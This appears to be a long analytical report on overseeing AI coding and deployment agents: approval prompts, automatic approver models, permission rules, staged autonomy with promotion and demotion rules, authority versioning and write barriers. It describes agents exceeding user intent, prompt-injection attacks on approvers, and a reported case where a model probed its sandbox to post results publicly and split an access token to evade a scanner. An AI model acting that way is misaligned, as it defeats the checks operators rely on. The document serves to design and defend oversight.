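Even an alert user could not properly judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

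### What a human adds to the automatic check

Anthropic also compared the two approvers' decisions on each command. The check blocked 800 commands that humans approved and allowed 6 that humans blocked.

| | Human blocked | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either approver could veto a command, together they would block 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone blocks 89.0%, so adding a person at every prompt gains about half a percentage point. The gain might be smaller in practice, because a user who knows that software has already checked the command has another reason not to read it.

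Humans blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed, which were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding a second human reviewer wouldn't make the prompt reliable either. If two testers each blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and made their mistakes independently, together they would block about 25%.

### Limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the article announcing the check as the new default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. An engineer guarding her own production database would probably do better than 13.6%, though the experiment can't show by how much. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the check refused in the same experiment.

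Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Claude did serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm.

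The results in the March report are less favorable. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude was overeager, meaning it tried to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. The check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

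To test the check against deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Improvements to the check reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* later reported that an outside security researcher had carried out successful attacks on the check, and that Anthropic told him the product was working as designed.

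### How a model approver decides

Anthropic uses a separate AI model as the approver, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Its designers remove everything the agent writes in its own words from the approver's input, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. They also remove the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain planted instructions. As a result, the approver sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the approver may have no way to tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

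The model works in two stages to save computing. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. The model reasons through the case at length only if the first stage blocks the action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate on the overeager cases from 6.6% to the reported 17%.

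In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, it assumed that approval of an earlier, similar action covered the new one. A human approver could easily make the same mistake, and a precise written grant helps both humans and models avoid it.

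A model that reads only the command also can't determine what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to delete old build files and recompile a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, where someone has changed the build instructions, the same command deletes the source code.

The system Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives an approver model a short report of what the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. Caper keeps the changes if the approver agrees and otherwise restores the earlier state. On tasks where a harmful tool looked harmless, harm occurred in 7.8% of Caper's runs and in at least 35.3% of runs with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks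 in which the tool was harmless. Caper's developers built this set of tasks, and each system attempted each task only once.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its container, so it can't try a production deployment and undo it. The closest substitute is the rehearsal on a copy of the orders service.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Rules can spare people the fatigue of reviewing every request, but someone has to be willing to write rules that settle whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

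The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked every time | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
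| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection, though they felt just as much in control as everyone else. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they were prompted to decide each time, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. No task in the simulation needed private data, so a rule of "never" for such data would not have blocked any of them, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

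Flagging a risky action to a person helps only if that person is prepared to refuse it. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant, but participants still approved 46% of them.

No money or data was at stake in the simulation, and the groups differed in other ways, so the effect of writing rules can't be isolated. The gap between the second and third groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

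Even a firm rule works only if the actions it covers are identified correctly. Yan had a model sort tools into categories by their descriptions, then simulated "never" rules based on those categories. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Rules based on a system identifier or a number avoid this problem, and the deployment proposal uses both.

### Permissions for personal data

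If people dislike prompts and avoid firm rules, software might learn their preferences from earlier answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explored this in a study of 205 people in the United States. Participants helped train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about which personal data it could share with which tools. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. The researchers reminded participants of this possibility every time.

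No participant got every decision right, judged by the researchers' list of what each tool needed. Only 18.7% chose appropriately for at least 90% of the data types they saw. Participants shared too much considerably more often than too little, although they were more careful with sensitive data. They withheld their social security number in 46% of cases, sometimes when the task required it.

Participants had said beforehand which data they thought the assistant would need for some tasks. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and 38% of the time when they correctly thought it wasn't. An approver who has independently worked out what a task requires seems much better able to refuse, although the people who worked it out correctly may also have been more careful in general.

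The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and from people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

Accuracy here means matching what the person would have chosen. These people overshared, so a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes without asking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so the clicks are poor evidence that this person wants the system to decide alone next time.

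### Making an approval mean something

People should get few requests, each worth their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling, not a study of people, to argue that a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe. Suppose a reviewer blocks half of the dangerous requests when she gets ten requests a day, but only 5% when she gets 200. A filter that sends her only the ten it rates riskiest might miss a fifth of the dangerous ones. She would still block 40% of all dangerous requests, eight times as many as without the filter.

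Agents can ask for approval less often if people approve a plan instead of each step, as some agents already do. Teams can also sort actions by risk, so that some are allowed freely, some need approval and some are prohibited. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends sorting actions this way, based on developers' experience. It also advises teams to treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks. An engineer who finds no fault in a new version may still not want the agent to release it right away.

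Each request should also show what will happen if the approver agrees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoices into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only this last step looks harmless.

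In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full history reduced it to 32.5%. The lowest rate, 24.2%, came from a display that quoted the instructions and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, as each display had only 20 participants. People using the last display also took about 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

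The agent must not be able to produce the confirmation itself. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her inbox without doing so. Her instruction was only text, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. A real confirmation reaches the enforcement point through a channel the agent can't write to. The agent also shouldn't be able to choose a more lenient approver. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings can't replace manual approval with the automatic check.

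Some requests should be refused no matter who approves them. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", even if the user asks. One example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block the most dangerous deletion commands outright, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a page on Anthropic's site about its customers. A Claude Code user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a hard deny restricts the agent and its approver but not the user. To restrict the user too, the organisation has to withhold the credential the action requires.

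Refusals also need a limit, because an agent that is refused tends to look for another route. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and it stops if nobody is there to ask. A limit matters because an approver that is right 89% of the time is weak against repeated attempts. If each dangerous request had an independent 11% chance of approval, at least one would get through 30% of the time in three attempts and 90% of the time in 20. Manual approval is also risky if the person responding has already approved 50 other requests that day. For an agent with production access, it is safer to stop and call someone who hasn't been routinely approving its requests.

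### Who should approve the deployment agent

The request to deploy the orders service up to 900 times should go to a second person, the one responsible for that service in production. She answers for the damage if a release corrupts customers' orders, and she isn't on the team that wants faster releases. If she led that team, the decision should go to someone outside it, following the usual separation of duties.

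The service owner should make the decision, using the findings of the team that ran the rehearsal and weighing the benefit of faster fixes. An engineer on the deployment team would be approving his own team's proposal, probably in the middle of other work. A fixed rule can enforce a limit of ten deployments a day but can't determine whether ten is sensible. A model could point out gaps in the evidence, but it can't accept a risk on the company's behalf, and consent is what Anthropic's model misjudged.

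The approver makes only one of these decisions every 90 days, so she can spend an hour on it. Before opening the proposal, she should write down what she thinks the agent needs, because people in the data study refused a request more reliably when they had seen for themselves that it was unnecessary. She should get the rehearsal report directly from the evaluators. If she approves, she should confirm the stored proposal from her own account, with a physical security key that the agent can't use. She should also be free to approve less than the team asked for.

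Confirming all 900 individual releases at 33 seconds each would take her only about eight hours, but she would probably soon stop reading such routine requests. The enforcement point should therefore apply the proposal's limits and conditions to every release.

A separate model can also check each release, as long as it can block a release but not approve one. Anthropic's check blocks production deployments by default, so a team using it would have to write a narrow exception for this service. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to reviewing each action by hand when his work touches production infrastructure.

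The deployment team can do the same for changes to the database's structure. The engineer on call should confirm each change after seeing exactly which data it affects. If 2% of releases include such a change, that means 18 confirmations in 90 days. After three refusals in a row, from the rules or the model, all deployments should stop until that engineer has found out why, but the agent can keep editing and testing.

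## Widening authority in stages and withdrawing it

The service owner can approve up to ten deployments a day but let the agent make only one a day at first. The team then needs to know what would justify raising the limit and what would lead it to withdraw the agent's permission to deploy.

### What each stage can show

Designs for staged autonomy vary in the names and number of their stages, but most move an agent through roughly five. The table applies these stages to the deployment agent.

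| Stage | What the agent does | What the team can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reads past releases and watches engineers deploy | Whether the agent has the information it needs and, if it records predictions, how often they match the engineers' decisions | What the agent's own actions would cause |
| Drafting | Prepares releases that engineers deploy | How often engineers correct its work | Whether the engineers checked carefully |
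| Acting after approval | Deploys each release once an engineer agrees | Whether it carries out an approved release properly in production | What it would have done with the releases the engineer refused |
| Acting within small limits | Deploys one release a day without confirmation | How its unfiltered decisions turn out for real customers | How often rare failures occur, or what happens at ten a day |
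| Acting under monitoring | Deploys up to the full limit while software and engineers watch | Which problems appear only over weeks or under load | Anything the monitor doesn't recognise |

A clean record in the approval stage reflects the work of both the agent and the engineer who reviews its releases, because the engineer has already refused the worst ones. The team should therefore count the refused releases.

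The small-limits stage produces too little data to establish a low failure rate. Two weeks at one deployment a day gives 14 deployments, and even if all of them go well, they rule out only failure rates above 19%. The stage is still worth having, because it limits the agent to at most one bad release a day when it first works with the real database and real customers.

None of this shows that the agent improves the service. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for running online services, grades evaluations by what they can establish. Replaying past incidents is realistic but benefits from hindsight. A trial deployment shows that people use a system, and only a controlled comparison in production shows that outcomes improved. Of the 22 language-model systems audited in the survey, 14 only advise, six investigate without changing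 anything, and two can change a live service. Neither of those two has had a controlled comparison in production. The deployment team could run one with little effort by randomly assigning suitable releases to the agent or an engineer and comparing how many from each group have to be withdrawn.

### The Digital Apprentice promotion rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit rule for how an agent moves from one autonomy level to the next, which most descriptions of autonomy levels leave out. The agent has a separate level for each skill, so it could deploy routine releases alone while still only drafting database changes. It starts by observing, then drafts in a sandbox, then produces outputs that a human must endorse before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

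An observing agent produces nothing that anyone could correct, so the first promotion needs only a human's authorisation. Every later one must satisfy this rule, in which ∧ means "and":

promote if and only if C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (Q1, if a scorer exists) ∧ H = 1

The first two terms use the correction rate ρ(W), the share of outputs in a window W that a human had to correct. Windows don't overlap, so no output counts twice.

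- C1, improvement: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃). The rate in the current window must be lower than it was three windows earlier. Comparing across three windows is meant to allow for ordinary ups and downs.
- C2, few remaining corrections: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ. The current rate must not exceed a threshold τ, which the organisation chooses.
- Q1, automatic scoring: if the organisation has a validated program for scoring quality, a set share of the outputs in the window must reach an acceptable score. Without such a program, this term drops out.
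- H, authorisation: H is 1 if a human has explicitly authorised the promotion and the system has recorded it. The agent can't promote itself.

Suppose the deployment agent is drafting releases in windows of 50, and a release counts as corrected if an engineer changes or rejects it. In four successive windows, the engineers correct 6, 4, 3 and 2 releases, or 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%. The team has set the threshold at 5% and has no scorer.

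The current 4% meets C1 because it is lower than the 12% of three windows earlier, and C2 because it is below 5%. The agent qualifies once the service owner authorises the promotion. At ten prepared releases a day, reaching this point has taken 20 working days.

Two corrections in 50 are weak evidence, however. An agent with a true rate of 12%, the rate at which this agent started, would need two corrections or fewer in about one window in 20, so the result is still compatible with that rate by the usual 95% standard. The team would need 124 releases in the final window, with two corrections, to rule out a rate above 5%.

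The improvement term doesn't make up for this. An agent whose true rate stays at 8% would meet both C1 and C2 by chance at about 19% of checks. If the team checks after every window, there is about a 74% chance that the agent will qualify at least once in six checks. C1 also excludes any agent that the engineers never correct, because its rate is always zero and can't fall. A team could fix this by waiving C1 when the earlier rate was already well below the threshold.

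The rule also weights every correction equally, so an engineer who rewords a release note adds as much to the count as one who stops the agent from dropping a database table.

The paper's pilot measured drift in the quality of a model's advice and did not test promotion. Weber and Taneja, who work at a company called Pheo, had one language model write professional advice and another score it, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when they turned an expert's material into structured guidance, fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. No agent earned or lost a level, and nobody knows how often the rule would promote an agent that didn't deserve it.

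### When the reviewer has stopped looking

An engineer can correct only the errors she notices, so the correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches. If 12% of the prepared releases are faulty and she catches a third of them, the team sees a correction rate of 4% and promotes the agent. The rate may also fall because she is getting tired, even if the agent hasn't improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency, and recommend "periodic seeded checks".

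In a seeded check, somebody plants known errors among the agent's outputs and counts how many the reviewer catches. Suppose another team plants 20 faulty releases over a month and the engineer catches 8, or 40%. Dividing the 4% correction rate by 0.4 gives an estimated error rate of 10%, and the agent should keep its current level of authority. The estimate is rough, because catching 8 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from 19% to 64%, which would put the error rate between 6% and 21%.

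The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts. If a reviewer caught an agent's faults at the same rate, a correction rate of 4% could mean that 29% of the agent's work had faults.

Weber and Taneja don't specify how many errors to plant or what catch rate is good enough. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, since a reviewer who spots an obvious typing mistake may still overlook a missing backup. The team must also leave the planted errors out of the agent's correction count, and the enforcement point must block a planted release even if the engineer approves it.

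### Soei's evidence for each level

*Soei*, by Khan and K S of Intel (2026), describes a system that passively records what coding agents do and determines whether a test or other independent check followed each piece of work, rather than relying on the reviewer's corrections. The paper proposes five levels of autonomy, each with evidence that an agent must supply first.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
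|---|---|---|
| 0 | Propose code | None |
| 1 | Edit files, with a human's approval | A record of which edits actually succeeded, and a report to the human on how much work ended unchecked |
| 2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of completion is either verified or flagged, the share of unchecked work is below a target, and no secrets have leaked into the record |
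| 3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on one another | A traceable origin for everything one session takes from another, and verification of at least 95% of completion claims |
| 4 | Merge and deploy without supervision, within a policy | A signed statement of origin for each product, success on tasks with known answers, a record that auditors can replay, and automatic withdrawal if results get worse |

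The 95% target is far from current practice. Khan and K S examined 45 real coding sessions in which agents had marked 322 items complete after editing code. Only 136 of those items (42%) had any check between the edit and the claim. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit.

The deployment agent would need level 4, but Khan and K S don't specify the most important number for that level, the required success rate, which they leave to be set for each kind of task. Their prototype also detects only that a check ran, so a failed test still counts as proof. In one audited case, it mistook copying files to a server for a test of them. With this agent, the same mistake would make deploying a version count as part of the proof that it worked. The sessions all came from one developer using one product, and no agent has yet gone through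 the levels.

The correction rule and Soei's levels each miss problems that the other can catch. An engineer may approve a release that no test has covered, and a release can pass every test even though no sensible engineer would send it out on the busiest day of the year. A team that can gather both kinds of evidence should do so.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives makers of driverless cars authority in three stages. Under the current rules, summarised in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and only then applies to deploy commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, a structured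 argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, and some provisions take effect later.

If a certain kind of crash never happens in 50,000 miles, the distance alone lets the manufacturer rule out only rates above about one crash per 16,700 miles. Human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. The mileage works better as a minimum requirement for experience, with most of the evidence for safety coming from the safety case.

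The DMV can also narrow a manufacturer's authority by restricting the size of its fleet or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and the manufacturer must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the new rules leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged.

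The best-known withdrawal took place under the earlier rules, on 24 October 2023, when the DMV suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension took effect immediately and had no set end. It covered only cars without a safety driver, so Cruise returned to the first stage, testing with a safety driver.

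A Cruise car carried out a pullover manoeuvre that increased the risk of further injury to a pedestrian and may have caused it. In its order on driverless testing, the California DMV objected that Cruise had not disclosed this at a meeting three weeks before the order, which made it harder for the department to evaluate the safety of the cars. A regulator that gets its evidence from the company it regulates has little to judge by if the company withholds some. The deployment team is in the same position if the agent writes the only account of its own failed releases.

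### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system made by Doctronic to take part in renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The agreement runs for 12 months, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason.

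| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

For each phase, the agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing score for any of them. Read literally, it advances the system to the next phase according to the number of patients. In a letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) added the condition that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins.

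About three months into the trial, the system was still in phase one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incident, according to its public page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to mislead the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

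TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the results Utah later released for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Where it recommended renewal, physicians agreed 91% of the time, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 31% of its referrals overly cautious, and the office called this caution welcome in a new system.

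If these rates held for 1,000 cases in phase two, the system would issue about 65 renewals that a physician would have held back for more information. A physician would review them soon afterwards, but the patient might already have the pills. In phase three, most such renewals would never be reviewed. If the system made ten bad renewals in a month, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance.

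The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, objecting that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. The trial continued, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's agreement rates are not evidence about those companies' systems, and they may stop being evidence about Doctronic's own if it changes. The Stanford researcher Michelle Mello has warned that a vendor may be able to change a tool substantially after its adoption without the same scrutiny.

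### Why demotion should be faster than promotion

Promoting an agent too late loses some time, but demoting it too late is worse because a faulty agent's mistakes affect customers while the team collects evidence. Weber and Taneja's system therefore lowers an agent's level automatically as soon as the correction rate exceeds a second threshold. It does the same when requests look too different from those the agent has handled before, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. To regain its level, the agent must satisfy the whole promotion rule again and receive a new authorisation.

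The demotion threshold should be higher than the promotion threshold, or the agent will be repeatedly promoted and demoted by chance alone. If the deployment team used 5% for both, an agent with a true rate of 4% would exceed the threshold in about a third of its windows. With a demotion threshold of 10%, it would do so in only 1.4% of windows. But the higher threshold makes a real decline slower to detect. An agent whose true rate has risen to 12% would exceed it in only 56% of windows, and each window takes five days at ten deployments a day.

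A correction rate shouldn't be the only trigger for withdrawing authority. One release that corrupts customers' orders is reason enough to stop the agent within minutes. To catch problems before any customer notices, Khan and K S suggest replaying a set of old tasks after each model upgrade and demoting the agent if its results get worse.

Designers disagree about how authority should be restored after it is withdrawn. Weber and Taneja always want a human to authorise it, whereas in Shajari's trading tests the old limits returned automatically once the market was normal again. Both approaches can be right, depending on why authority was withdrawn. If only the surroundings changed and they have since changed back, the original evidence for the agent's level of authority applies again. But if the agent itself failed, that evidence was misleading, and someone should find out why before relying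 on more evidence of the same kind.

Automatic demotion has its own risks. An attacker who can set off false alarms can stop a team's releases without breaking into anything. Cutting off an agent in the middle of a database change may also do more damage than letting it finish. It is usually safer to immediately withdraw permission to start new deployments, and to have the on-call engineer either complete or undo the one in progress.

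### Approvals that outlive the authority behind them

A demotion can also come too late for actions the system has already approved. Shajari's solution is to put a version number on the agent's authority, which he calls an authority epoch. His example is a trade that waits in a queue:

1. The agent proposes an order that lies within its limits. The system approves it and marks the approval with the current version, 41.
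2. While the order waits, new evidence shows that conditions have changed. The agent's trading limit shrinks, and the version becomes 42.
3. A worker program takes the order from the queue. The enforcement point compares the two numbers and rejects the order.
4. If the agent still wants to trade, it needs a complete new authorisation under version 42.

Nobody edited a policy in this example, so a system that cancels old approvals only when an administrator changes a rule or permission could have sent the order to the market. Shajari mentions a similar failure described by OWASP, a security organisation, in which a purchasing agent gets approval, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old approval.

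The number counts changes to the agent's authority, so it goes up whether authority grows or shrinks, and stays the same if a new assessment leaves authority where it was. Some approvals also depend on a fact about one action. If an engineer withdraws her review of a release, the approval of that release should no longer count, even though the agent's general authority hasn't changed. Shajari adds an optional second version number for such cases.

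The comparison helps only if it happens just before the action takes effect. If the enforcement point checks the number and the order reaches the broker two seconds later, authority can shrink in between. To close this gap, either a mechanism must check the number and carry out the action as one indivisible step, or the broker must check the number itself. Shajari tested the rejection only at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker and did not evaluate these stronger guarantees.

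When the deployment agent's daily limit falls from ten to one, the change in version number would cancel every waiting release. A deployment may take several minutes to move from server to server, so the enforcement point should compare the version numbers again before the deployment reaches each group of servers. Copies and successors of the agent may hold approvals of their own, so they need the separate ledger of ancestors.

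### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company withdrew internal access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The company had given some staff limited, monitored access.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when it used the token, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner.

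The monitored stage revealed this behaviour, which OpenAI's tests before deployment had not been able to reveal. Those tests were designed for earlier models, which gave up when they met such an obstacle, so testers had little reason to check what a model would do if it kept trying for an hour.

OpenAI paused internal access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

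Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and by 20 July had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

OpenAI stopped first, built tests from the failure, and then returned to a limited stage, as a careful procedure would prescribe. The evidence for the return is harder to assess. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replayed cases or the share caught, and the replay covered only known kinds of failure. Its severity ratings are also open to question. One of the misses rated low-severity was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.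 OpenAI doesn't mention any outside review of the decision. Users who can dismiss the monitor's alerts may also come to do so by habit.

### A schedule for the deployment agent

The service owner could approve a schedule like this one together with the grant.

| Period | What the agent may do | Evidence for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant starts | Prepare releases that engineers deploy | At most two corrections in 124 releases, and engineers catch at least 16 of 20 planted faults |
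| Days 1–14 | Deploy once a day, after an engineer confirms | No release that anyone had to withdraw |
| Days 15–30 | Deploy three times a day without confirmation, except for database changes | No withdrawn release, and no more failures than in releases that engineers made |
| Days 31–90 | Deploy up to ten times a day under monitoring, with database changes still confirmed | None, since the grant ends |

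The service owner authorises each step, and if the evidence is insufficient, the agent keeps its current permissions. By day 30 the agent will have made at most 48 deployments without confirmation. If all of them succeed, that rules out failure rates above about 6%. The owner may reasonably decide that three unconfirmed deployments a day are enough.

The schedule allows at most 662 of the 900 deployments granted, and the other 238 expire unused. Reducing the agent's authority requires no meeting. If a release damages customers' data, the agent immediately goes back to drafting. If two releases are withdrawn in the same week, it goes back to one confirmed deployment a day.

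The team will use these rules only if it can deploy without the agent. Engineers should keep making some releases themselves throughout the 90 days, so that someone still knows how to do it if the agent loses its permission.

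## Write barriers against self-granted authority

The deployment agent's schedule, daily limit and end date are records in a file or database, and they restrict the agent only if it can't edit them. A write barrier prevents such edits by checking each change when a system tries to save it.

The term "write barrier" comes from memory management. In many programming languages, a garbage collector finds data that a program no longer refers to and frees the memory. Because the program may change its references while the collector works, the language adds a few instructions, called a write barrier, to each operation that stores a reference. These keep the collector's records accurate. Unlike a garbage collector's barrier, a barrier on authority refuses some writes. Both run as part of the write, so they apply regardless of which part of the program made the change or why.

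An AI system may not save changes to its own limits, to the component that enforces them, or to the tests used to evaluate it. If only the limits were protected, the system might remove the check that enforces them. If the enforcing component were protected too, the system might still weaken the tests, and even a careful approver would then raise its limits based on false evidence. The system may propose any of these changes, but somebody else has to save them.

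### Agents that widen their own limits

The agent that gave itself write access to a user's home directory ran on Dispach, a program for running agents. Dispach keeps an agent's settings in one file and gives the agent a tool for changing them, which doesn't ask the user to confirm. Hossain and Mahmud added a barrier to this tool and tested it in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*. They divide the settings into three classes:

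- Capability fields determine what the agent may do, such as which tools are on and when it runs. The agent may change these.
- Scope fields determine where the agent may act and who can reach it. They include the writable directories, the people who may send it messages and the network address it listens on. The agent may not change these.
- Gate fields control enforcement, such as the list of forbidden commands and the check on writes after the agent has read untrusted material. The agent may not loosen these.

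The barrier protects six scope and gate fields. For five of them, it rejects any new value, even a stricter one, because the tool can't always determine whether a value is stricter. This is cruder than allowing all reductions in authority, but it doesn't rely on a comparison that could be wrong.

The barrier also blocks the change when the owner asks for it in conversation. The tool cannot distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's, and a stranger's message could persuade the agent to let in more strangers. An owner who wants wider limits has to edit the file directly.

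Hossain and Mahmud wrote 18 requests. Six are indirect: the user wants an outcome, and changing a protected field is the shortest way to get it. For example, one owner wants to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Another six are direct and name the change. The last six are controls, requests for legitimate changes that should succeed. Every request gives the agent permission to change its settings, because the model changed nothing in early trials without that permission.

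The experiment compared the barrier against no protection and against three versions of a prohibition in the agent's instructions. One version names the six protected fields, another describes the forbidden effects, and the third does both. The experiment also tested the barrier twice, once with neutral tool descriptions and once with Dispach's usual ones, which name the protected fields. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the more advanced of the two main models.

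| Protection | Indirect requests: protected value saved | Direct requests: protected value saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt doing both | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Barrier, neutral descriptions | 0 of 36 (3 attempts) | 0 of 36 (23 attempts) |
| Barrier, normal descriptions | 0 of 35 (no attempts) | 0 of 36 (25 attempts) |

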